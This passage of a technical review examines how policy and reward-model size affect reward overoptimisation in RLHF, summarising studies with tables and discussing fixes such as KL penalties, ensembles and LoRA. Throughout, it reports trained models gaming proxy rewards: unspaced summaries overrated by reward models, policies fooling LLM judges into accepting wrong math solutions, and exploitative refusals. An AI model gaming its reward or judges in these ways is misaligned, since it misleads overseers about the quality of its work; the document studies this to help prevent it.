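| Pandemic restrictions | Good health and economic outcomes at low political cost | The same, without political cost | Imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection |
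| Insulin | Low total cost for the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, which lowered risk but raised cost |
| Riverraid | High game score | Surviving with little shooting | Survived longer and also scored higher |

In the traffic task, suppose ten cars drive at 30 metres per second while an eleventh waits on the ramp. The average speed is about 27. If the eleventh car merges and all eleven slow to 25, the average falls, even though the eleventh car can now reach its destination. Small policies let the car merge, while larger ones kept it on the ramp.

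The insulin agents changed more gradually. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agent's extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented would have. The proxy was a reasonable medical goal, but it left out cost, which a poorer patient might care about.

In most of the tasks checked, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, even for trained agents that exploited the proxy. A proxy reward can therefore track quality well across an agent's typical behaviour and still lead a larger agent to a worse strategy.

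### Why the results might differ

One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues' larger policy had only five times as many parameters as the smaller one, so a sudden shift could have occurred outside that range. They suggested that such a shift might come once policies could manipulate the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey with no new experiment on size, argues that more capable policies move from exploiting surface features, such as length, to manipulating the evaluator.

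Another difference from SFT models is that Pan and colleagues' agents had no pretraining, and some were tiny. For the merging task, the network the researchers chose as a trustworthy reference had a single hidden layer of four units. Such small networks may be unable to learn some exploits, such as recognising an outbreak early enough to impose restrictions before others see the need. A 1.2B SFT model can already write long, confident or flattering answers, so it may not need more parameters to exploit a reward model that overrates such answers.

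Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from their SFT models, while Pan and colleagues compared trained agents without controlling for how far training had moved them. If training moves larger agents further, they could exploit the reward more in the uncontrolled comparison but not at equal KL.

The type of reward may also matter. A hand-written reward that omits political cost does so in every situation, so an agent that discovers the omission can exploit it throughout training. A learned reward model's errors vary more between inputs and may be worst on unfamiliar text. If distance from the training data determines how often a policy's outputs trigger those errors, two policies at the same KL could exploit the reward model to a similar extent.

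### Pretrained policies on hand-written rewards

Larger policies don't always exploit a hand-written reward more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, at four sizes from 2B to 32B. They used GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, instead of PPO. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, while another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235B model judged how often each policy's responses exploited the reward.

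| Policy | Reward for form only | Reward with keyword check |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies exploited both rewards less. Even the smallest policy could refuse every question, since that takes little skill, but the larger ones may have been better at giving a useful answer. The starting models may also explain some of the difference, because these rates include faults that a policy had before reinforcement learning. Larger policies could still get worse, though. With the form-only reward, the judge rated the 32B policy's response below its SFT model's in 54.9% of comparisons.

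The effect of size also depended on the algorithm. In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. As model size increased from 2B to 8B parameters, the exploitation rate fell from 67% to 46% with DAPO but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO.

*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. But it compared finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of policy size during reinforcement learning.

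### Policies of different sizes with the same AI judge

Other recent experiments used a fixed language model as the judge. Such a judge is closer to a learned reward model than a hand-written rule is, though these judges were not trained on human comparisons for the task.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against a list of criteria written for that question, and the criteria it marked as met determined the reward. Three stronger models checked the same criteria for evaluation only.

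Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected. This share started near 39% at every policy size and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. All three policies reached similar rewards from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones scored higher with the stronger models. The larger policies therefore ended with a smaller gap between the two scores, even though the stronger models rejected a similar share of their newly met criteria.

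The score from the stronger models peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400, the end of the run, for the 32B policy. These peaks give no sign that larger policies overoptimise sooner, though there was only one run at each size.

Changing the judge made a much bigger difference than changing the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7B policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better judge can't correct for what the criteria leave out, and judges who compared whole responses without the criteria still preferred the starting model.

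In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train 0.5B and 1.5B policies on school math problems. The judge received each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how often it accepted wrong solutions, rescaled so that 0% is the rate before training and 100% means it accepted all of them.

| Judge | Steps to reach 30%: 0.5B policy | Steps to reach 30%: 1.5B policy | Late in training: 0.5B policy | Late in training: 1.5B policy |
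|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 | 37.4% | 41.4% |

The larger policy took longer than the smaller one to exploit three of the four judges, and about as long to exploit the 7B judge. With a 50% threshold instead, the larger policy exploited the 7B judge sooner, after an estimated 90 steps compared with 192 for the smaller policy. But three of the four runs with the smaller policy never reached 50%, so the 192-step estimate is uncertain. Wang considers the evidence on policy size mixed, and two sizes with two to four runs each are too few to settle the question.

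These runs also differ from ordinary overoptimisation because neither policy became clearly more accurate with any of the judges. Gao and colleagues' results contradicted other findings at OpenAI about how much preference data reward models need. Wang mistakenly attributes this contradiction to their result on policy size.

The evidence that larger policies overoptimise sooner comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained a 4B and an 8B policy against the same 4B judge using an online version of DPO. The 8B policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy's near step 320. The larger policy may exploit the judge more at the same KL, or it may only move away from its starting point faster.

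## An open reproduction with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models

In 2024 Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit summarisation system with open models. Larger models again wrote better summaries, but two of the four smallest policies learned to write without spaces between words, and their reward models scored this text highly. The policy and the reward model were the same size in those runs, so the results don't show which one caused the problem, though later studies of the same task narrow down the cause.

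### Four runs at each size

The reproduction used Pythia, a family of open models designed for comparing sizes. Within each system, the policy, reward model and value model were the same size, either 1B, 2.8B or 6.9B parameters. SFT used 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, and the reward models were trained on 92,858 comparisons. During PPO, each policy generated a million summaries, which took more than eight passes through the posts. The KL coefficient was 0.05, as in OpenAI's work.

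Huang and colleagues repeated all three stages with four random seeds, so every run had its own SFT model, reward model and policy. OpenAI had reported one main run per size, and readers can't tell from a single run whether a system works in some runs and fails in others.

They also used a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value separately for each stage. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Using a single value makes the work easier to repeat, but it may suit one size better than another.

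GPT-3.5 compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. It chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time, and win rates generally rose with model size, though the paper shows most of them only in a graph. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B policy. The two failed 1B policies won less than 20% of their comparisons, which puts them about 480 Elo points behind the best 6.9B policy. The gap between the small and large policies in OpenAI's study was only about 69 points.

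### What the reward models had learned

| Reward model's agreement with | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| People, on news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The reward models' agreement with people on the Reddit summaries varied by less than half a point between seeds, too little to explain the differences between sizes. Agreement rose by about 2.8 points per doubling of model size from 1B to 2.8B, and by about 1.5 points per doubling from 2.8B to 6.9B. The test was fairly demanding, because the training data compared summaries from 47 pairs of sources and the test data covered 241 pairs. The reward models had also seen no news summaries in training.

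The larger reward models' gain in average accuracy probably came mainly from pairs where labellers found the answer obvious. Labellers had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9, and Huang and colleagues were puzzled that accuracy was high at both ends of the scale. The likely explanation is that 1 and 9 stand for certainty about opposite summaries, with the close calls in the middle. On this reading, the 1B reward model agreed with labellers on 69% of the clearest pairs and the 6.9B model on 77–80%, while both agreed with them on only 56–59% of the closest calls.

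The 40% agreement with GPT-3.5 is stranger, because random guessing would give 50%. A reward model with 40% agreement ranks most pairs in the opposite order from GPT-3.5. A policy trained on its scores would tend to move towards summaries that GPT-3.5 ranks lower, and GPT-3.5 was also used to evaluate the finished policies.

Yet the same 1B reward models agreed with people 63% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-3.5's, they could agree with GPT-3.5 less than half the time only if GPT-3.5 disagreed with people more often than not. That seems unlikely, because GPT-3.5 agreed so well with the two larger reward models. The 1B reward models and GPT-3.5 probably differed systematically, for example in how they rated some feature of style. Huang and colleagues concluded that the 1B models had learned a different set of preferences but didn't identify those preferences. The 40% agreement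 rate is also an average over seeds, so it doesn't show whether the reward models used in the two failed runs disagreed with GPT-3.5 the most.

### Two runs that earned more reward and wrote worse summaries

The two failed 1B policies ended about 50 and 85 nats from their SFT models, while OpenAI's 1.3B policy, trained with the same KL coefficient, ended 18 nats away. At 0.05 per nat, the penalty reduced the failed policies' rewards by about 2.5 and 4.25 points. These deductions were large compared with the standard deviation of the 1B reward models' scores on the test comparisons, which was about 1.7. Even after these deductions, both policies earned a higher total reward than the other 1B runs.

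One of the summaries begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", continues in the same way, and ends with a request for opinions and advice. You can still work out what the post was about, as you can with the odd dialect of OpenAI's most heavily trained policy in 2020. PPO had successfully maximised its objective, but the reward model overrated this kind of text by enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

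A 1B policy could also learn to write normal summaries. In one published example, the post to be summarized is about a 22-year-old who has developed feelings for a friend while living with his girlfriend. The 6.9B reward model, which was not used to train the 1B PPO policy, scored that policy's summary at 2.9, the human-written one at −1.7 and the 1B SFT model's at −3.4.

### Policy, reward model or learning rate

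All four 1B runs used the same learning rate and two turned out well, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. It could still have contributed, because larger updates move a policy further from its starting point in a given number of steps. A lower rate might only have delayed the failure past the end of the run.

The policy's small size may be the problem, since Anthropic's small policies were hard to stabilise even with a 52B reward model. But *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used PPO on the same task with a policy and reward model of 410M parameters each, and the win rate rose during training. Those runs covered about 130,000 summaries, roughly an eighth as many as Huang and colleagues' runs, so small models may fail only in longer runs.

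The most informative evidence comes from Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on the Reddit task with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. A stronger model labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the finished policies against human-written summaries. This was Skywork, an 8B reward model, for the 1B and 1.5B policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others.

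| Policy | Reward model | Win rate of SFT model | Win rate after Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 1B, five times the comparisons | 15.7% | 63.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1B | 46.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |

The first row closely resembles the failures with PPO. The 1B policy's win rate reached 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0%. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries averaged 52.9% over the run, barely better than guessing.

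With five times as many comparisons, a reward model of the same size averaged 58.3%, and the 1B policy finished at 63.3%. This was a single run, and Ono and colleagues had adjusted the KL coefficient for each amount of data. Still, a 1B policy can finish well with a better reward model, and a 1B reward model can be good enough when trained on more data. Adding even more data didn't help consistently, as ten times the comparisons gave 55.3% and twenty times gave 64.1%.

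The 6.9B policy complicates this account, because it improved from 46.4% to 87.3% with a reward model of just 1B parameters. The change of judge explains little of the difference from the first row, since GPT-4.1 Nano scored the 1B policies at only 28.6%. But GPT-4.1 Nano also labeled the training data for the 6.9B policy's reward model, and its labels may have been better. The 6.9B result, too, comes from a single run.

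If the result holds up, a weak reward model did damage only when the policy was also weak. One possible reason is that a larger policy moves less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found. Another is that a 1B SFT model may more often produce the odd text that the reward model overrates, which reinforcement learning could then amplify.

Parameter count is also only a rough measure of how weak a model is. The Qwen2.5 policy and reward model were only 50% larger than the 1B Pythia pair that collapsed, and the same Skywork model labelled the data and judged the results. Yet the Qwen reward model's accuracy averaged 65.8% during training, and the policy's win rate more than doubled. Qwen trained for 500 steps rather than Pythia's 2,000 because its proxy reward levelled off sooner. The collapse at 1B is therefore a finding about Pythia with this amount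 of data and training, not about all models of that size.

KL divergence isn't a reliable warning sign across studies. In Ono and colleagues' runs, the 1B policy's gold reward peaked at a KL of around 100 nats, higher than that of either of Huang and colleagues' failed policies. A developer therefore can't take a KL limit that was safe for one system and apply it to another.

### The experiment that would tell

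The direct test is to run PPO with all four combinations of a 1B or 6.9B policy and a 1B or 6.9B reward model. If the 1B policy stops failing when its reward model has 6.9B parameters, the small reward model was necessary for the failure. If the 6.9B policy fails with the 1B reward model, the small reward model was sufficient. If PPO fails only when both models are small, that would confirm the pattern in Ono and colleagues' results.

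Three precautions would make the answer clearer:

- Each combination needs many seeds. If half of all runs fail, four runs in a row will still succeed by luck about 6% of the time, while eight will do so only 0.4% of the time.
- The value model should stay the same size throughout, instead of growing with the reward model as it usually does.
- The 1B pair should be run again at several learning rates, for long enough that a lower rate has time to fail.

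An easier first step would be to restart PPO from a failed run's SFT model, using the reward model from a successful run with a different seed. Anyone could do this, because Huang and colleagues published their trained models for every seed. If the policy then trains normally, the original reward model was at fault. If it fails again, the cause is more likely to be the SFT model or chance.

### How endings and length affect the score

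Several implementation details also affect the results, and some of them look at first like effects of model size. For example, the reward model's training loss applies only at the end-of-text token, so the scores it produces at earlier tokens are meaningless, and a summary without that token has no valid score. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the earlier scores range from about −7 to 0.2, while the valid score at the end is 0.65.

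To solve this, the program has the policy write exactly 53 tokens and cuts the text at the first end marker. If there is no end marker, it ignores the reward model and gives a fixed score of −1. This teaches the policy to finish and prevents it from raising its score by writing endlessly, but it doesn't address missing spaces.

Giving unfinished summaries a score of −1 could also cause trouble. Scores are set so that human-written summaries average zero, and in two published examples the 6.9B reward model gave 1B SFT summaries −3.4 and −4.0. If a policy's own reward model scored it that low, the policy would at first get a higher reward for never finishing than for finishing an ordinary summary. Huang and colleagues' trained policies did learn to finish, so the incentive evidently wasn't decisive. Huang and colleagues also took care during SFT to use different markers for the end of a text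 and for the padding after it. Programs that use one marker for both usually exclude it from the SFT loss, so the model never learns to stop.

Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread without changing their average. Rewards of 1 and 5, for instance, become 2 and 4. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but whitening made little difference when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. Whitening, which is unrelated to model size, therefore lowered the win rate mostly by shortening the summaries.

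PPO policies wrote longer summaries than SFT models, but length doesn't explain the benefit of PPO, because PPO policies also won more often at every length relative to the human-written summary. Within each model, longer summaries won more often. GPT-3.5 may be biased toward longer summaries, or they may be better when the limit is 53 tokens.

### The same task without a reward model

DPO removes most of this machinery. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained the same three Pythia sizes on about 92,000 of the Reddit comparisons with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods start from the same quantity:

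z = β · log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) )

Here z is the difference between the rewards that the policy's probabilities imply for the preferred response, y₁, and the rejected one, y₂. The methods use z differently.

| Method | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | A larger gap always lowers the loss |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Nothing to gain once the gap reaches 1 |
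| IPO | (z − 1)² | A gap above 1 raises the loss again |

Rafailov and colleagues trained each model for one pass through the data, with seven values of the KL coefficient β. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones on 256 posts. With that many posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

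With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The 1B model had much lower win rates than the two larger models, moved much further from its starting point with the same β, and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed hardly any with IPO. IPO generally overoptimised less than DPO and SLiC, as one would expect of a loss that discourages excessive gaps.

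With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9B runs produced their best summaries within the first quarter of the data, about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. The 1B and 2.8B runs also tended to decline after the first quarter. Rafailov and colleagues checked each run at only a few points, so we can't tell from their curves whether the 1B model peaked before the others. It differed more clearly in how far it had drifted by then and how poor its best summaries were.

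Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates with roughly half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate as KL increases, but they don't show that DPO follows the PPO formula in particular.

### Responses that nobody compared

A policy can overoptimise a reward even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which does not fully constrain the policy because it depends only on the ratio of probabilities between responses in the data.

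Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people have compared only the first two.

| | SFT model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 30% | 60% | 6% |
| Rejected response | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| Response that nobody compared | 40% | 20% | 92% |

Both policies make the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one, so z is β · log 3 for both and their losses are identical. But Policy B gives the third response almost every time, even though the data contain no information about its quality. Real prompts have far more possible responses than comparisons, so many such solutions exist. In a toy problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

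During PPO training, the reward model would at least score such a response, though perhaps wrongly, whereas ordinary DPO gets no score for it.

This also helps explain why the usual training statistics don't reliably indicate quality. With DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at picking the preferred summary had almost no relation to its win rate. With IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models were better at both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size.

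### Small models and length

Small models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues had the DPO policies summarise new posts, then predicted each summary's implicit reward from its length alone. The implicit reward is the log ratio of the summary's probabilities under the policy and the SFT model. Length explained far more of the variation in this reward for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more at every size when the KL constraint was tight.

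They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its starting point, learns the simplest features that separate good responses from bad ones. Length is easy to learn because the preferred summaries in this dataset tend to be slightly longer, with a median of 32 tokens against 30. By following this weak pattern, the policy can end up writing summaries much longer than those in the data.

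When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8B model's training, the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL and quality, and may have made overoptimisation worse. Length therefore can't have been the only feature the policies exploited. It also wasn't the main fault in Huang and colleagues' unspaced summaries.

### Two sizes become one

In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a 1B policy has a 1B reward model. A larger model is better at both writing and judging summaries, and no choice of settings can separate these two effects. The poor results at 1B could come from a policy too weak to write well, a reward too crude to guide it, or both.

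The 1B model again did worst in the DPO runs, even though DPO has no value model, clipped update, reward whitening or fixed score for unfinished text. None of these PPO features is therefore necessary for small models to have trouble. The learning rate could still be a cause, because Rafailov and colleagues also used a single learning rate for all three sizes.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, which combine the policy and the reward in one model, on the same comparisons as their reward models and in the same order. The DPO models' implicit rewards predicted people's choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. The researchers suspected that the reward model has an easier task because it can change a score through its output layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to achieve the same change.

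Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a worse collapse. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 1B, DPO's win rate peaked at 52.3% and ended at 49.2%, while Dr.GRPO's peaked higher, at 55.8%, and ended at 21.0%. This is the opposite of the pattern that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, where DPO and its relatives are more susceptible to overoptimisation than standard RLHF. Ono and colleagues had tuned the KL setting for both methods, so DPO's advantage didn't come simply from a stricter constraint chosen in advance.

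Online DPO uses a separate reward model, so the policy and reward model can again differ in size. The policy generates two responses, the reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss trains the policy on that pair. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied each size independently, using Huang and colleagues' largest reward model for the gold labels. Enlarging the reward model from 410M to 2.8B parameters let a 410M policy reach the same win rate at a lower KL. Enlarging the policy over the same range, with a 410M reward model, made training more tolerant of responses generated by an earlier version of the policy. The 2.8B policy stayed close to its best result even with 64 updates between rounds of generation, while the 410M policy fell well short of its best with 16. Enlarging the reward model did not increase this tolerance.

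## Whether fixes for overoptimisation work at every size

Researchers have tested few fixes for overoptimisation on policies of more than one size. The best evidence is for combining several reward models, which helped with reward models from 7M to 1.3B parameters. But the PPO experiments on fixes used only one policy size per task, so most evidence on how policy size affects fixes comes from other algorithms.

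### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B reward model with several penalty coefficients. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early.

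At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward than those trained without one but no more gold reward, so the extra proxy reward came from the reward model's errors. PPO's clipped update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

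They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run, and they tested only one pair of model sizes. If the result holds elsewhere, the right KL penalty coefficient depends on the size of the reward model. Gold reward peaks at a higher KL with a larger reward model, so a penalty that stops a run near the peak for a small reward model would stop it too early for a large one. The same coefficient can also stop runs at very different points, as happened with the collapsed 1B policies in the open reproduction.

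### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If one of them overrates a bad response, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

mean: R = (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ

worst case: R = min Rᵢ

variance-penalised: R = mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

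The variance penalty lowers the reward when the reward models disagree, and λ controls how strongly. Here are three invented responses scored by three such models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.10 |

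The mean still ranks the second response above the good one, because one high score can outweigh two low ones. The other two methods rank it below the good one, but with λ = 0.1 its variance-penalised score would be 1.04, again slightly above that of the good response. None of the methods catches the third response.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4B-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, and a 7B gold reward model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts, differing only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. In most experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

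For best-of-n with 44M reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with exact labels and by 70% or slightly more with noisy ones. These percentages exaggerate the gain because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. In direct comparisons scored by the gold model, the ensembles trained on noisy labels beat single reward models about 58% of the time.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

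The next table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's result higher than that of a single reward model of the same size. All the comparisons use noisy labels.

| Method | 7M | 44M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Best-of-n, worst case | 58.8% | 58.3% | 71.2% |
| Best-of-n, variance-penalised | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, mean | 50.8% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
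| PPO, worst case | 57.9% | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| PPO, variance-penalised | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

The benefit didn't shrink as the reward models grew. With best-of-n, it was much larger at 1.3B, for reasons that aren't clear. With PPO, the two conservative methods did slightly better with larger reward models, but the results varied by three or four points depending on which single model they were compared with, so the trend may not be real. Averaging was the least reliable method with PPO, and at 7M it was hardly better than using one model.

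The 1.3B PPO runs lasted 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because the policy changed more slowly against the larger reward models. The advantage of the ensembles was less clear at 3,000 steps than at 6,000. A test that gives every size the same number of steps could therefore miss a benefit that appears later at large sizes.

Ensembles also take more compute to run as the reward models grow. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning five copies of a model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. But PPO then needs scores from all five copies, and five 1.3B reward models together have more than four times as many parameters as the 1.4B policy.

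Choosing the best single reward model in advance isn't a reliable alternative. Among five 44M reward models trained on exact labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise with best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. Although the losses differed only slightly, this result counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that reward models with equal loss withstand optimisation equally well.

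In one published example, conservative ensembles reduced repetition but didn't make the answers accurate. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model names the right one, then repeats several times that it is a major hub and a popular destination. The policies trained against conservative ensembles repeat themselves less, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and the other puts it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south.

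### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

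Reward models averaged 65.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries at 220M parameters, 69.3% at 770M and 71.4% at 3B. Models of the same size differed by less than a point in accuracy, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, at every size. PPO increased this disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

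Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors, and each gave overly high scores to responses chosen using the others. This effect persisted in larger models. Ensembles built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did. The result also weakens Bai and colleagues' test with split preference data, because comparing two reward models with the same pretraining can understate how much a policy has exploited one of them.

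Combining scores is also difficult because each reward model's scores can have a different zero point for each prompt. The worst-case method uses the lowest score, so it ignores a model whose scores are all much higher than the others'. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards zero. They still found that the worst-case method performed less well than the mean, the median and a penalty for disagreement, although it had done well for Coste and colleagues.

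Even the more varied ensembles didn't end overoptimisation. Policies wrote summaries that were too long when trained for quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble had the same bias, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

A much larger reward model may remove a bias that the members of an ensemble share. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested this with reward models from 7B to 72B and a single 7B policy, using GRPO. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model, which also gave the best chat scores after a correction for style.

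### Training a small share of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cuts the memory that RLHF needs. It freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

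In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues compared LoRA with full training on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S). They used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and kept the reward model for each task fixed. LoRA reduced peak memory during reinforcement learning by 20–27%.

The researchers concluded that LoRA did slightly worse than full training on the smallest model and matched it on the largest. This is broadly true of most tasks, but not of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often a larger PaLM 2 model preferred each policy's summaries to those of a fixed model.

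| Reddit summaries | XXS | XS | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 16.0% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Full training | 48.4% | 77.7% | 87.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 31.7% | 79.5% | 86.5% |

At the smallest size, LoRA achieved only about half the improvement of full training, but the two methods were within three points of each other on the other four text tasks.

On one of those tasks, operating a phone's interface, reinforcement learning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 24.3% to 11.7% with full training and to 14.6% with LoRA, while both larger models improved. Sidahmed and colleagues compared only finished policies, so their results don't show whether training fewer weights delays overoptimisation.

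### Learning from an older policy's responses

Ordinary RLHF alternates between generating responses and training on them, which leaves some of the hardware idle. Asynchronous RLHF does both at once, so the policy learns from responses generated by an earlier version of itself. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much this hurts training by generating enough responses for N updates at a time. When N is 64, the policy has changed 63 times by the last update.

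With PPO and a 410M policy, the win rate fell as N grew, though N = 2 was almost as good as N = 1. Stale responses slowed the policy's progress, but all the runs had roughly the same win rate at a given KL. Similarly, the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment changed how far the policy moved but not its gold reward at each distance.

PPO did best with fresh responses but lost much of its advantage with stale ones. Stale responses hurt online DPO the least, so the researchers used it to compare policy sizes, and found that 2.8B policies were hurt less than 410M ones. They showed PPO's decline only at 410M.

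One way to speed up online DPO also worked better at larger sizes. The policy generated four responses to each prompt instead of two and trained on only the best and the worst. At 2.8B parameters, this reached the same win rate as ordinary training about 2.5 times as fast. It moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, but the extra divergence shrank as the models grew.

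The researchers then trained an 8B chatbot with both versions of online DPO. Each had a win rate of 57.2% against human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. This confirms that the method can work at 8B, but they trained a chatbot of only one size, so the result doesn't show whether the trend continues.

Larger policies may tolerate stale responses better because they change less with each update, which would keep an older version of the policy more similar to the current one. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy had changed less than their 1.2B policy after the same number of steps.

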